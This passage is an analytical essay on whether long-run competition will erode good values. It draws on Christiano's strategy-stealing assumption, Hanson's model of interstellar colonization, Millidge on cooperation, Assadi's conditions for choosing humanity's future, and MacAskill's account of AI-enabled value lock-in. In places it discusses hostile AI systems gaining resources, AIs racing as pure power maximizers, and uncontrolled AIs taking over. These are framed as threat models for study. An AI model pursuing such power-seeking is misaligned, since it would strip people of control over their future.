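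On this view, selection favours patience. Patient investors end up with most of the money. People who care about the distant future may have more children to help shape it, and may use their political influence to shape the next century's government instead of to win current disputes. Christiano concluded that people's wishes about their own near future will eventually have little influence, and that the future will probably be much more altruistic than the present.

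Hanson also expects patience to win, but he predicts that the winners will want descendants above all. Christiano's argument weakens that prediction. For most of the next million years, an investor who wants as many descendants as possible at the end will behave like one who wants a galaxy full of concert halls by then. Selection acts on behaviour, so it will barely favour one over the other during that time.

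Christiano gives two reasons why history doesn't look like this. First, animals don't plan backwards from distant goals, so the ones that spread are those with immediate urges to eat, mate and hold territory. Similarly, organizations that value expansion for its own sake expand more easily than those that would do so only as a means to something else. Second, values don't pass reliably from one generation to the next. Someone who sets up a charitable foundation has to hire staff from the general population, and their values gradually pull the foundation back towards the average. Minds that could plan far ahead and choose their successors' values would have neither problem.

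One reader objected that people's values might change a good deal before they built such minds, and that a mind with stable values might be too inefficient to survive against other designs. Christiano thought people would more likely than not manage the transition, but he put the chance below 90%. He added that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it won an irreversible victory such as killing everyone else. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a rival could reason very well about the future and still have an advantage from not keeping its values stable.

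Christiano gave this kind of reasoning its usual name in a 2019 post, *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that agents with good values can copy any rival's strategy and so suffer no built-in disadvantage. The term comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy. The extra mark from the opening move would never hurt the first player.

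Christiano's post opens with an argument he credits to Jessica Taylor. Suppose AI systems with goals hostile to people control 1% of the world's resources, and people control the other 99%. If we divide the people into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI systems, all hundred parties are in the same position. Each should then end up with about a hundredth of the influence, so people should keep 99%. The arithmetic is sound, so any doubt has to be about whether the groups would be as good at gaining influence as the AI systems.

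### What it costs to spend early

Suppose two parties start with equal wealth, which grows by 2% a year if its owner reinvests all the income. One reinvests everything, while the other spends 1% of its income on worthwhile ends, so its wealth grows by only 1.98% a year. The ratio of the spender's wealth to its rival's halves in about 3,500 years. A party that puts off the spending keeps up with its rival and can spend everything at the end.

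The loss from spending early has a limit if growth does. Let the rival's wealth grow by a factor *M* in total before growth stops, and let the other party give up a fraction *c* of its growth rate. That party ends up with roughly

M^(−c)

times as much wealth as the rival. Hanson's estimate of 10^70 atoms in the galaxy gives a generous upper limit for *M*, since it allows one present-day fortune per atom. At 2% a year, growth on that scale would take about 8,100 years.

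| Fraction of growth given up | Final wealth as a share of the rival's | Share of the two parties' total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 85% | 46% |
| 1% | 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.00001% | 0.00001% |

People who are unwilling to wait could therefore enjoy a little of their wealth along the way and still keep a large part of the future. But if they gave up a twentieth of their growth, they would end up with almost nothing compared with a party that gave up none. This assumes that the richer party doesn't take what the poorer one has.

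The competitive disadvantage might be much smaller still in space colonization. Brian Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, notes that Carl Shulman had applied similar reasoning to this case the year before. Suppose two neighbouring civilizations start to spread at the same time, one wanting to create good lives and the other wanting only to expand. Each sends out probes that build more probes wherever they land. Such a probe already has to carry a vast store of technical and astronomical data, so a few extra instructions to create good lives once the expansion is over would add almost nothing to its mass. If they slowed it by one part in a trillion, the slower probes would be a hundredth of a light year behind after the rival's had travelled ten billion light years. Chance differences in the distances between stars would matter far more.

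The expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race between probes ends before a handicap of a trillionth can decide it. If space went on forever, even that handicap would be too much, because the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones. Copying errors should not corrupt the probes' instructions on the way, since software can be checked.

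Waiting billions of years before enjoying anything takes extraordinary self-control. It may be easier to program that self-control into a probe than to find it in a person, but someone has to want to program it, and the builders have to be right that the probe will still aim to create good lives when it arrives.

Tomasik accepts that, by such reasoning, some altruism may plausibly survive, because some altruists will fight for power as hard as anyone, but he expects them to be a minority. Corporations and governments plan ahead too, and he doesn't see how thinking about the next million years would help anyone displace them from power. Selfish people who expect to live for billions of years will be just as patient as altruists. He also thinks much of today's kindness comes from feelings that evolution happened to leave in place, and that competition would remove them. Powerful agents would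 still help one another because they benefit from it, but compassion for animals and others with nothing to offer in return might disappear.

This is a fair correction to Christiano, whose argument shows at most that selection spares long-range values, not that most of them are kind. He based that on a separate judgement that people's long-term wishes resemble the moral views they profess and would look reasonably good to him after reflection and bargaining. He guessed that a future built on a mixture of people's values would be perhaps ten times worse by his own standards than one built on his values alone, and probably not a thousand times worse. He admitted that his evidence came mostly from academics and intellectuals. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a paper written in reply to him, concludes that nobody has a principled way to put precise probabilities on the outcome, because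 so many unknown factors will interact.

### Waste and real disadvantage

When a parent hires a guard to protect the children at night, the guard does the work, the parent's values direct it, and the children are what the parent values. Most people today fill all three roles themselves, because they work largely for their own benefit. In a world of advanced AI, machines might do all the work, directed by human values, for the benefit of people who did nothing useful.

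Once machines can do any job better and more cheaply, humans will almost certainly lose the competition to be the best workers, but human values could survive. In Bostrom's example, an architect rents one mental module after another until she uses little of her own mind at work. She has lost her place as a worker, but whether anything valuable has been lost depends on who receives the earnings and what they do with them. If the earnings pay for her to live a long and interesting life elsewhere, outsourcing has not harmed her.

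AI alignment is the technical problem of getting machines to serve human values, and solving it may take time and computing power that a careless developer would save. Even if it took neither, some values might still be a handicap in competition because of their content, however faithfully the machines served them.

Competition can also leave everyone worse off without favouring any particular values. Two countries that fear each other build large arsenals, although both would rather have small ones and spend the money on other things. In a race to settle the galaxy, each side might burn up whole star systems to get ahead, although each would prefer that everyone went slower. Everyone involved would gain from an agreement to stop, so nobody opposes one in principle, though it may be hard to reach.

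Scott Alexander's well-known essay *Meditations on Moloch* warns about competition among many agents. In Beren Millidge's summary, Alexander worries that AIs able to copy themselves quickly would compete so intensely that they would lose their original values and become identical maximizers of power and reproduction. This could happen in two ways. The AIs might all want to keep music, for example, but each give it up for fear of falling behind, in which case a treaty could save it. Or AIs that never wanted music might displace those that did, and would have no reason to sign such a treaty.

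Agents that want only to grow are the hardest case. A machine that wants to make as many paperclips as possible, a stock example in writing about AI, needs metal and energy to make them. Neither it nor a lover of music would want to burn a galaxy for a slightly faster journey, so the two could agree not to. An agent that values expansion for its own sake gives up nothing it values by burning the galaxy. If it also liked having weapons, it would not agree to limit them. Others could keep up by copying its strategy, but they would destroy whatever they had hoped to use the galaxy for.

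Some possible set of values almost certainly has an advantage over good ones, so a critic who is free to invent any rival will find one that wins. That rival can do harm only if somebody builds it or selection produces it. Nobody today is a pure expander, but organizations and people come to value for their own sake things they first wanted as a means, such as money or market share. Christiano's remark about organizations suggests that this already helps them grow. A long series of such small changes could produce something close to a pure expander without anyone intending it.

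### The cost of keeping values the same

A party that postpones its concerts must still check, without delay, that its successors like music. This need is the most serious weakness of the strategy-stealing assumption, because it doesn't depend on strange rivals or the physics of space travel.

Suppose two lineages of artificial minds redesign themselves every few years to keep up with new technology. One wants music to survive, so before handing over control to each new design, it tests whether the new mind still cares about music. It must also reject some faster designs because they are too unfamiliar to understand. The other lineage lets any capable successor inherit its power, so it skips the tests and adopts the faster designs. The table above shows the outcome for the first lineage if the tests and rejected designs reduce its growth by 5%.

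The careful lineage could save money by testing less, but some of its successors would then stop caring about music, which it would count as a loss. The careless lineage counts every successor as a success, so it has no need for tests and no such losses. An agent that grows by copying itself faces the same problem, because it will make fewer copies if it can't be sure they will stay loyal. Countries have founded colonies that later broke away but still spread the parent country's language and institutions. A ruler who cared only about loyalty might never have sent the settlers.

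Selection should favour some level of stability in values between the extremes. A lineage careless enough about preserving its values to change completely in every generation would pass on nothing, including its carelessness. The most rigid human societies haven't become the most powerful, which suggests that the best level has been well short of the maximum. But humans die, can't read one another's minds and raise children who disagree with them, so this evidence may tell us little about software.

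The resources needed for checking are also likely to depend on what a lineage is doing. Copying an existing program exactly takes almost none, and Shulman's probes would need little more than that. Verifying the values of a mind that works on entirely new principles might take a great deal. Lineages that check less carefully should therefore gain the most while technology is changing quickly, and gain less if minds reach a design that nobody can improve. A lineage that kept its values through the period of rapid change might be safe for a very long time afterwards.

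### Other possible handicaps

Scruples may not survive competition, because a party that refuses to lie, steal or break treaties has fewer options than one that will do anything. But other parties prefer to deal with someone they can trust. Millidge points out that liberal societies, which let people with different beliefs work together, outcompeted most others during the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. However, two or three centuries of human politics are a small sample of the arrangements future minds could try, and some of the untried ones may be both crueller and stronger.

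It makes sense to put off good things until the competition ends, but waiting doesn't prevent the harm done by a cruel strategy. If the most productive workforce were one that lived in constant fear, an owner who cared about suffering would have to either accept lower output or cause the suffering. That suffering would happen during the competition, and might outweigh all the good the owner could later do with the winnings.

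People who care about biological humans also have something fragile to protect. A rich civilization could easily feed everyone, since humanity now uses less than a ten-trillionth of the Sun's output. Defending them might require far more resources than feeding them, because they need air and food and an enemy could take them hostage.

Reflection also takes time, so someone who thinks carefully about what is worth doing with a galaxy may find that less thoughtful people have already launched their probes. Those people might win even if their haste was a mistake by their own standards. People may also be easier to persuade of some values than of others, for reasons unrelated to whether the values are good.

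Several of these handicaps could also affect bad values. A tyrant has to make sure that his successors stay loyal to his vision, and a fanatic may have taboos that make it harder to win. So the list doesn't show that good values will generally lose. The most worrying handicaps affect anyone who wants something specific to last, and the clearest example is the need to check successors.

### Hanson's race between the stars

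In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) built the most detailed model of what unrestrained competition might select for. The model describes a wave of colonists spreading through space by sending out "seeds", which land at "oases" such as stars. Each successful seed grows into a colony that eventually launches seeds of its own. Whoever reaches an unclaimed oasis first gets it.

Many seeds die on the way. If a colony launches *N* seeds and it takes *A* launches, on average, for one to survive, the colony has

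G = N / A

successful offspring. Suppose a colony waits 100 years, builds 1,000 seeds, and can expect one in 100 to survive. It will found ten new colonies, which is more than it needs to keep its place at the front. A rival that leaves after 60 years with only 100 seeds founds just one colony but moves on 40 years sooner. After a thousand such steps, the rival's descendants are 40,000 years ahead, and the slower colonists keep arriving to find the best places taken. At the very front, therefore, colonists go as fast as they can without dying out. This happens when *G* falls to one, so that only one seed from each oasis survives to found another colony.

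Colonists at the front would put enormous resources into making seeds tougher. If the danger is the same all along the route and only one ordinary seed in a trillion would get through, halving the danger at every point raises the odds to one in a million, so colonists would put up to a million times as many resources into each tougher seed. Anything they spent on other purposes would slow them down. Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns through the "cosmic commons" and leaves ash. The colonists who had fallen behind would mostly be trying to catch up, and wouldn't stop to build lasting civilizations.

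This looks like what Bostrom feared, on the largest possible scale, but it depends heavily on Hanson's assumptions. Hanson supposed that technology had stopped improving, that colonies varied in their values and were free to act on them, and that the race had gone on for many generations. He ignored differences in the resources needed to defend an oasis. He also assumed that nobody could enforce property rights in places not yet reached. In an online exchange that year, Hanson explained that the resources needed to catch colonists who slip ahead of the wave would rise roughly exponentially with their lead.

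The weakest point in Hanson's argument may be the number of generations it assumes. *Space races*, a later paper on how fast civilizations might settle the universe, contrasts his model of many short hops with one of long-range colonization that has few generations and uses limited resources, so competitive pressure might lead to different strategies. A value with a small advantage can need hundreds of generations to become common. If probes could fly straight from one galaxy to the most distant ones within reach, there might be only two or three generations, too few for selection to have much effect. Most of the future would then reflect whatever values the first launchers gave their probes.

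Hanson argued that colonists in a hurry would ignore resources that took too long to exploit, such as most starlight and most of the mass of stars. He used this to explain how a wave of aliens could have passed our region long ago and left it looking untouched. If he was right, those resources would still be there for anyone willing to stay and use them. Slower waves of colonists with different values might do so, but Hanson admitted in 1998 that he hadn't considered them.

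Ten years later, Hanson gave these stragglers a much larger role in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), a chapter about life a million years from now. He now assumed that conquering a settled oasis would take more resources than the oasis was worth. Colonists at the front could divert a tiny fraction of their resources to people who stayed behind, and selection would act only weakly against this. Those who stayed would develop their own oasis, then resettle the empty ones nearby, and the region would become "lively and full".

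Each type of colonist inherits a share of the region in proportion to how common its ancestors were at the front, multiplied by how often they left people behind. Suppose a tenth of the colonists at the front love music and leave a settlement at one oasis in ten, while the rest don't care for music and leave a settlement at one in a thousand. The music lovers' weight is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, and the others' is 0.9 × 0.001, or 0.0009. The music lovers would then inherit about 92% of the region, despite having been only a tenth of the colonists at the front.

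Hanson called such choices "somewhat arbitrary", because selection for speed does little to determine them. This is a much weaker claim than that competition removes everything except the will to compete. Nearly all of the settled universe would eventually lie far behind the front, so the values of those who stayed would matter more than the values of those who raced. But the settlers' ancestors would first have to keep some love of music through the race, which they could do only if selection for speed had not worked strongly against it. Hanson added that selection among the settlers might eventually favour some kinds over others, but he did not analyse this.

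Hanson thought there was at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants. He neither praised nor condemned the world he described. Its colonists would lead hard lives, but he thought they could still find happiness and nobility in them.

### Whether competition creates what people value

Millidge, an AI researcher, has questioned whether competition erodes values. In a keynote at a workshop in San Diego in December 2025, he observed that plankton live near the limit of what their environment can support, in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. Many kinds of plankton still exist, though one should have replaced all the others long ago if competition produced a single perfect competitor.

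Part of his explanation is that no organism can be good at everything, since energy spent on one ability is not available for another. Each new species also creates openings for others that can feed on it or live alongside it. And when one type becomes very common, other organisms gain more by learning to exploit or resist it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. It counts against the prediction that competition will produce identical maximizers. But Millidge grants that plankton presumably have no values, and a world full of different creatures could still contain nothing anyone would care about.

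Millidge's main argument is that fierce competition among our ancestors produced creatures who make friends, play and care about justice. Groups that cooperate can defeat individuals who don't, so evolution favoured affection and loyalty. Anger helps us punish cheats. Curiosity and play help a young animal discover things it would never find by sticking to what it knows. Because these drives solve general problems, he thinks competing AIs may develop something like them. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) also treats morality as a set of evolved solutions to problems of cooperation, and applies this view to superintelligent AIs.

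A standard example from game theory shows how self-interest can support honesty. Two traders each earn 3 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat, while a trader who cheats an honest partner earns 5. If they will never meet again, cheating earns more. But if there is a probability *w* after each deal that they will meet again, and one act of cheating leads both to cheat from then on, the expected total is 3/(1 − *w*) for honesty and 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*) for cheating. Honesty then earns more whenever *w* is greater than one half.

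Millidge lists conditions under which such cooperation leads to values like ours. The agents need roughly equal power, something to gain from one another, the ability to communicate, memories long enough for reputations to matter, and a limited ability to calculate. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they can't work out in every case whether stealing would benefit them. An AI that could work it out might cooperate nearly all the time without having anything a moral philosopher would call a value. AIs that could read one another's minds might not need the parts of morality that deal with cheats.

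Some of the conditions could fail badly. If one AI became stronger than all the others together, it would not need allies. AIs that each cared about a single thing would have less to trade than people, who want many things. Minds that could merge might not remain separate agents. Millidge speculates that merging could produce "super-minds", which would have to suppress parts that began reproducing for themselves, as a body suppresses cancer. He thinks they might end up with fairly good values, since each mind would join only if the whole offered something it could accept, but this would protect only minds that had something to bargain with.

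Several readers of the talk replied that useful cooperation is a poor substitute for friendship. One distinguished between caring about a friend for the friend's own sake and helping because it has proved useful. The second kind of helping ends as soon as it stops being useful, just as someone who has used the same appointment calendar for years will switch on hearing of a better one. An AI that is good at strategy could work out when to explore, cooperate or retaliate without feeling curiosity, affection or anger. Another reader noted that a world containing only companies would be dead, even though companies have reputations and keep agreements.

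These replies identify a gap in Millidge's argument. People evolved real affection partly because they couldn't evolve the ability to calculate the value of each friendship. That explains why affection appeared in animals, but it also suggests that minds better at calculating might do without it. Real affection could still be an advantage if other minds preferred allies who had it, though Bostrom's doubts about signalling apply to this too.

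The human record is also less encouraging than it first appears. Cooperation developed mainly among people of similar power, and one reader pointed to how humans treat other animals. Another said that no natural force systematically produces goodness, and linked this to what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls "deep atheism". Millidge mostly agreed, in what appears to be his own reply. He maintained only that competition can produce goodness and did so in human evolution, and he accepted that AIs might cooperate with one another but not with humans.

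Consciousness may be more likely than friendship to survive competition. Even agents that wanted only growth would have to build spacecraft, solve unfamiliar problems and keep becoming more intelligent. If any mind that understands itself and its surroundings well enough is conscious, competition that demands such intelligence could not remove consciousness. The society without conscious beings that Bostrom describes would then be impossible, at least for as long as the competitors were whole minds. But competition might still make much of that consciousness miserable, since Tomasik suggests that pain arose because it helps animals learn, and that suffering may be an important part of learning quickly.

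### Which facts would decide the matter

What probably matters most is how much growth a lineage must give up to make sure its successors share its values. On the generous assumption about growth used above, a lineage that gave up a tenth of a percent of its growth would keep most of its position, while one that gave up 5% would lose nearly everything. Neither Christiano's argument nor the replies to it include an estimate of this amount. Some values may also survive more easily than others, since it is easier to check that a successor wants more computing power than that it wants meaningful lives.

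Whether slightly inefficient values survive also depends on how long the competition lasts, because a handicap that hardly matters over three generations can be fatal over a thousand. Such values can survive if technology soon reaches its limits and a few long journeys are enough to settle the reachable universe. But small handicaps add up if minds keep redesigning themselves for a very long time or have to cross space in many short hops.

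It also matters whether late arrivals can take what others already hold, because patience helps only people who still own something when the competition ends. Shulman's argument about space and Hanson's later account of the settlers who stay behind both depend on the answer, which has more to do with weapons and distances than with values.

How bad it would be to lose the competition depends on whether affection, curiosity and consciousness are useful to very capable minds or only to minds with our limitations. If these traits come with advanced intelligence, even a future won by the most ruthless competitors could contain much that people care about. The answer may stay unknown for a long time, at least for consciousness. Evidence about how many resources it takes to check successors could come much sooner, because anyone who builds minds in software has to decide from the start how much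 checking to do.

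## Whether anyone can stop the change, and what stopping it would cost

When people began to farm, more than 10,000 years ago, they got more food from a given area of land than foragers did, so their societies grew larger. As their numbers rose, they fought foragers over land and tended to win. Foragers died, moved away or took up farming, until nearly everyone farmed. Yet early farmers were worse fed and had more disease than foragers. Jared Diamond, who popularized this history, called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Guive Assadi (2023) replies in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that it wasn't really a mistake, because no one chose it.

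Suppose some land can feed either 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers, and a poor diet makes each farmer half as good a fighter. As a group, the farmers are still five times as strong. A band that refuses to farm will eventually lose its land to neighbours who do. Once a people's numbers have grown tenfold, they can't go back to foraging unless nine in ten of them starve. To prevent this, every band on a continent would have had to agree not to farm and to punish any that did, which no one in the Stone Age could have organised.

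Assadi treats this account as a plausible reading of the evidence, including genetic traces of farmers spreading across Europe. Many families may have been glad to plant grain because it fed more children, but nobody chose the combined result.

If a world authority had banned farming when people were still foragers, it would have spared their descendants thousands of years of hunger and disease, but it would also have prevented cities, modern medicine and much else that people now value about civilization. This supports Hanson's view that stopping change can do more harm than good. However, the benefits came very late, and nobody in 8000 BC had reason to expect them.

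### Whether any generation has controlled its future

Ben Garfinkel, who supervised Assadi's research, argues more generally in an EA Forum post that no generation gets to choose the future as long as competition is strong or random drift is substantial. No one decided that complex states would follow farming, that slavery would become common, or that divisions between men and women would grow stricter, and no one really chose the modern world either. A few groups, such as the early Christians, have still had a lasting influence.

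If so, it is unclear what people fear when they talk about losing control of the future. Garfinkel suggests some clearer worries. People might have unusually little influence over their own lives, or be unusually dissatisfied with the world. Or humanity might miss a rare chance to take control for the first time, by coordinating and then making some arrangements permanent. He notes that missing this chance would be bad only if the people who took it would have chosen something better than the default outcome.

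Bostrom proposes to take that chance by steering evolution. Hanson observes that values have always changed without anyone's permission. This suggests that success would be unprecedented, but it isn't an argument against trying.

Garfinkel also thinks technology has changed societies more than shifting values have. When people took up farming, their values changed largely as a result of the new way of life. They didn't start farming because they had grown fonder of slavery or hierarchy. He guesses that without technological and economic change, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed from that of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it did. Nobody has a scale for measuring how much whole societies differ.

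If Garfinkel is right, people can't preserve their values just by teaching them to children. A village that wanted to stay equal might have had to give up storing grain, because a chief can easily seize or tax stored grain. People who want to keep today's values may likewise have to control which technologies others adopt, which takes much more power than running schools.

### How long culture lasts by itself

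One reader objected that vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in China for centuries, even compared with southern China, where the climate and crops are more like India's. Garfinkel agreed that such differences can last. Europe has been mostly Christian and the Middle East mostly Muslim for more than a thousand years. He claimed only that technology matters more over long enough periods.

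Economists have tried to measure how long cultural differences last. Alesina and colleagues linked the farming tools people's ancestors used to attitudes today about men's and women's roles. Nunn and Wantchekon found that Africans whose ancestors lived in areas slavers raided heavily are less trusting. Schulz and colleagues found more individualism where the Catholic Church established itself earlier. According to *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), the institutions behind such differences vanished long ago. Expectations can keep a difference going after its cause has gone. If everyone in a town expects to be cheated, for example, an honest newcomer soon learns to be suspicious too.

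These effects are small. Typically, a difference of one standard deviation in the historical cause goes with about a tenth of a standard deviation in the present outcome, which would explain only around 1% of the variation between people or places. Some results are also fragile. The economist Morgan Kelly pointed out that the finding about trust loses its statistical significance without the respondents from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria, though dropping them removes about a quarter of the sample. However, studies that compare regions can't detect an influence that reached all of them equally, so they may miss the effects of the most successful ideas.

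A culture can keep its name for centuries while its beliefs and habits change, so it also matters which part lasts. Studies of twins suggest that parents strongly affect which religion their children say they belong to, but have little effect on how religious the children become.

Culture can evidently persist for centuries without anyone enforcing it, but none of this shows that people can control their descendants' values. What persists may have little to do with what anyone wanted to pass on. The slavers, for example, did not intend to make later generations suspicious.

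### Assadi's conditions for choosing the future

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future isn't necessarily bad. The term excludes compromises that leave everyone partly dissatisfied and competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections or a market for bread. Assadi says three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers.

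A world government could ban practices that are profitable or militarily useful but have results nobody wants. No state has ever ruled the whole world, though Assadi, like Bostrom, notes that political units have grown over history, which might suggest that a single state comes next. Even a world state that lasted a million years before breaking up would exist for only a small part of the time that Earth remains habitable.

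One country might also conquer the rest if its economy suddenly grew much faster than theirs. By Assadi's figures, the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. He suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. That looks too high, because Britain's output rose about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same increase would take a country from 15% to about 75%. A weaker rival with nuclear weapons might still be able to resist, as North Korea does with an economy about a twentieth the size of South Korea's.

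Coordination without a government has worked on a small scale. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. Each fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved one spot along every day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. States had a similar success with their agreement to stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

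Larger conflicts are harder to settle because a bargain can change the strength of the parties. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so they divide the disputed land and that country gets 60%. The land makes it stronger, so it may soon demand more. Assadi mentions a proposal that countries deposit large sums before signing a treaty and lose them if they cheat. Rivals might also jointly build machines to enforce an agreement.

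But each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the machine. In 2015, a programming contest asked for software that would appear to compare nuclear warheads correctly during an inspection but secretly accept fakes. The winning entry changed how much of the data the program examined, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass.

If defence is easy enough, nobody has to coordinate to resist the change. Before ships could reach the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, the islanders could keep foraging whatever farmers did elsewhere. Distances between stars might one day protect slower or more leisurely societies in the same way. That would give Christiano's patient altruists the safety they were waiting for, if they still held their values.

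### What the probabilities add up to

Assadi turns these conditions into a lower limit on the chance of an evolutionary future. If such a future is certain when all three conditions fail, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that no world government forms, a 60% chance that coordination then fails too, and a 50% chance that defence doesn't help either. By these estimates, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, or 21%.

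| No world government | No strong coordination | No defensive advantage | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| 70% | 60% | 50% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.8% |

The figure is a lower limit because a world government might form and still fail to control competition, or choose not to. Assadi argues, without defending particular numbers, that only someone with several very confident beliefs can dismiss the possibility. To get the limit below 1% with equal probabilities, a person must be about 78% sure of each condition. This is more demanding than it sounds because the later probabilities apply to worlds where the earlier conditions have failed. If countries can't form a world government even to avoid disaster, it is hard to be 78% sure that they will coordinate well without one.

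The limit also depends on Assadi's premise that competition would lead somewhere unwanted if none of the conditions held. If competition instead happened to favour roughly what people would have chosen, the true figure could be lower. Assadi also notes that the figure must come down to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, or uncontrolled AIs take over, before any of this happens.

Allan Dafoe coined the term "value erosion" for the possibility that competition permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could have achieved. A future could contain much that is good and still count as value erosion if it fell far enough short of the best that was possible. Assadi thinks value erosion is plausible, but he leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be.

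He also doubts that anyone can do much about the problem. He measures its tractability as the difference between the risk if nobody tried to reduce it and the risk that would remain after the best achievable effort. If that effort could reduce a 21% risk to 20%, the tractability would be one percentage point. People who worry about value erosion tend to believe that competition shapes history more than leaders' decisions do, which is also a reason to doubt that a few good decisions now would prevent that erosion.

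### How AI could make values last

Rulers have often tried to make their values permanent, but they died and their successors disagreed with them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could remove these obstacles. They call a feature of society "locked in" once most of the uncertainty about its long-run form has disappeared, so a locked-in society can still change, but only within a much narrower range of possibilities than before.

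The philosopher William MacAskill summarizes their method in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose one power dominates the world and wants its constitution to last:

1. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and to want to enforce it.
2. It gives this AI control over the police and army, or builds police and military machines that obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
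4. As working AIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to raising the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution. Two countries could use a similar method to enforce a treaty, if each could verify that the other's military and police machines would obey the treaty.

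MacAskill describes other ways values could last. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. A government might design citizens who sincerely approve of it, so it would not need to spy on them. People could also edit their own minds so that they never doubted their religion or party. MacAskill worries that social pressure would lead many ordinary people, not only fanatics, to do this.

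A regime wouldn't need all these powers at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can keep power for ten years and use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk of losing power shrinks quickly enough from one period to the next. If the regime has a 10% risk of falling in the first period, and the risk halves in each later period, its chance of lasting forever is about 81%. If the risk stays at 10% per period, the regime has only a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and is certain to fall eventually.

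### What lock-in requires

This kind of lock-in requires someone to be able to give an AI a complicated set of goals and confirm that it has them. The goals must persist as the AI learns and its surroundings change. Its owners must also use dominance, a reliable treaty or strong defences to keep rivals from overthrowing it. Finally, the owners must want permanence, as many people in history would have.

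In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, Hanson argues that a mind that never dies will not necessarily keep the same values. Firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, yet programmers keep changing what it does, and it tends to get worse over time. Hanson also doubts that a single AI project could get far enough ahead of everyone else to take over the world.

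His examples show that a long life is not enough to prevent change. But an AI's owners could keep the original AI and test every successor against it, while a city has no perfect copy of its founders to consult. A regime that designs its own citizens could also prevent the changes that cities undergo as people move in and out.

Keeping a perfect copy doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the original AI learned in its first year that the constitution forbids cruelty to people. A thousand years later, it has to decide whether the rule covers a mind that exists for half a second or is spread across 10,000 bodies. Its answer may be nearly arbitrary unless it first studies these minds, and studying them would make it a slightly different AI from the original. The constitution's practical meaning could therefore drift even if its words stayed the same. This drift would matter less once technology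 stopped producing new kinds of minds, which is one reason MacAskill expects a society that has discovered nearly everything to be more stable.

Even people who take lock-in seriously admit that the case for it is incomplete. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* counts lock-in among the weakest parts of that series and calls the series' main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill isn't confident that the relevant events will happen either, but he thinks they are likely enough to matter. He expects this century to remove about a third of the present uncertainty about how valuable the future will be, mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover.

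If he is right, people could stop values from changing, but they might preserve the wrong ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that AI could let parties make agreements that last indefinitely, even if both sides later regret them.

### Hanson's fear of decay

Hanson wrote in *On Evolved Values* that stopping evolution would take a strong government over the whole civilization. He rejected the idea mainly because of the risk of rot.

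In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson proposed adding rot to the list of disadvantages of global governance. He uses "rot" to mean the tendency of some complicated systems to work less well as they age. His examples include living bodies, firms, legal systems and software. Other systems grow and improve with time, so the question is whether a world government would rot or improve. Suppose a tax code gains a few exceptions every year, each of which somebody fights to keep. After a century, hardly anyone understands it. A country with a bad enough tax code loses business to its neighbours and may have to start again, but a world government would have no neighbours and so wouldn't face that pressure.

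The comparison with software suggests a limit to this argument. A program that keeps doing the same job on the same machine will work as well after a thousand years as it did at first. Programs usually decay because their surroundings change and programmers patch them in a hurry. Hanson seems to accept this, since he refers to the danger of stasis in "an actually changing universe". Lock-in is therefore easiest where the surroundings have stopped changing, because rot is less likely there.

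Hanson's other objection is that even a successful world government would eventually meet expanding alien civilizations, in roughly a billion years by his estimate. If they had kept evolving and ours had not, ours might be too weak to compete with them. He concludes that nobody can lock in values forever.

That seems right, but a good civilization would still be worth having if it lasted only a billion years. A civilization that restricts some kinds of competition also need not be weak, because it could keep improving its technology, claim nearby stars and prepare to defend them. The estimate of when the meeting will happen is also very uncertain. The objection is stronger against complete stasis than against a government that only taxes its most ruthless competitors, though even a small loss of growth could matter if defence turned out to be difficult.

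### Caplan's fear of permanent tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan shares Bostrom's worry that a bad world state would have no outside society to correct it. In a passage that Assadi quotes from "The Totalitarian Threat", Caplan writes that totalitarian rulers of the world couldn't borrow new ideas from freer countries, but they wouldn't need to, because they would have no rivals to fall behind. Stagnation might even help them stay in power, because it is easier to forbid all change than to work out which changes are dangerous.

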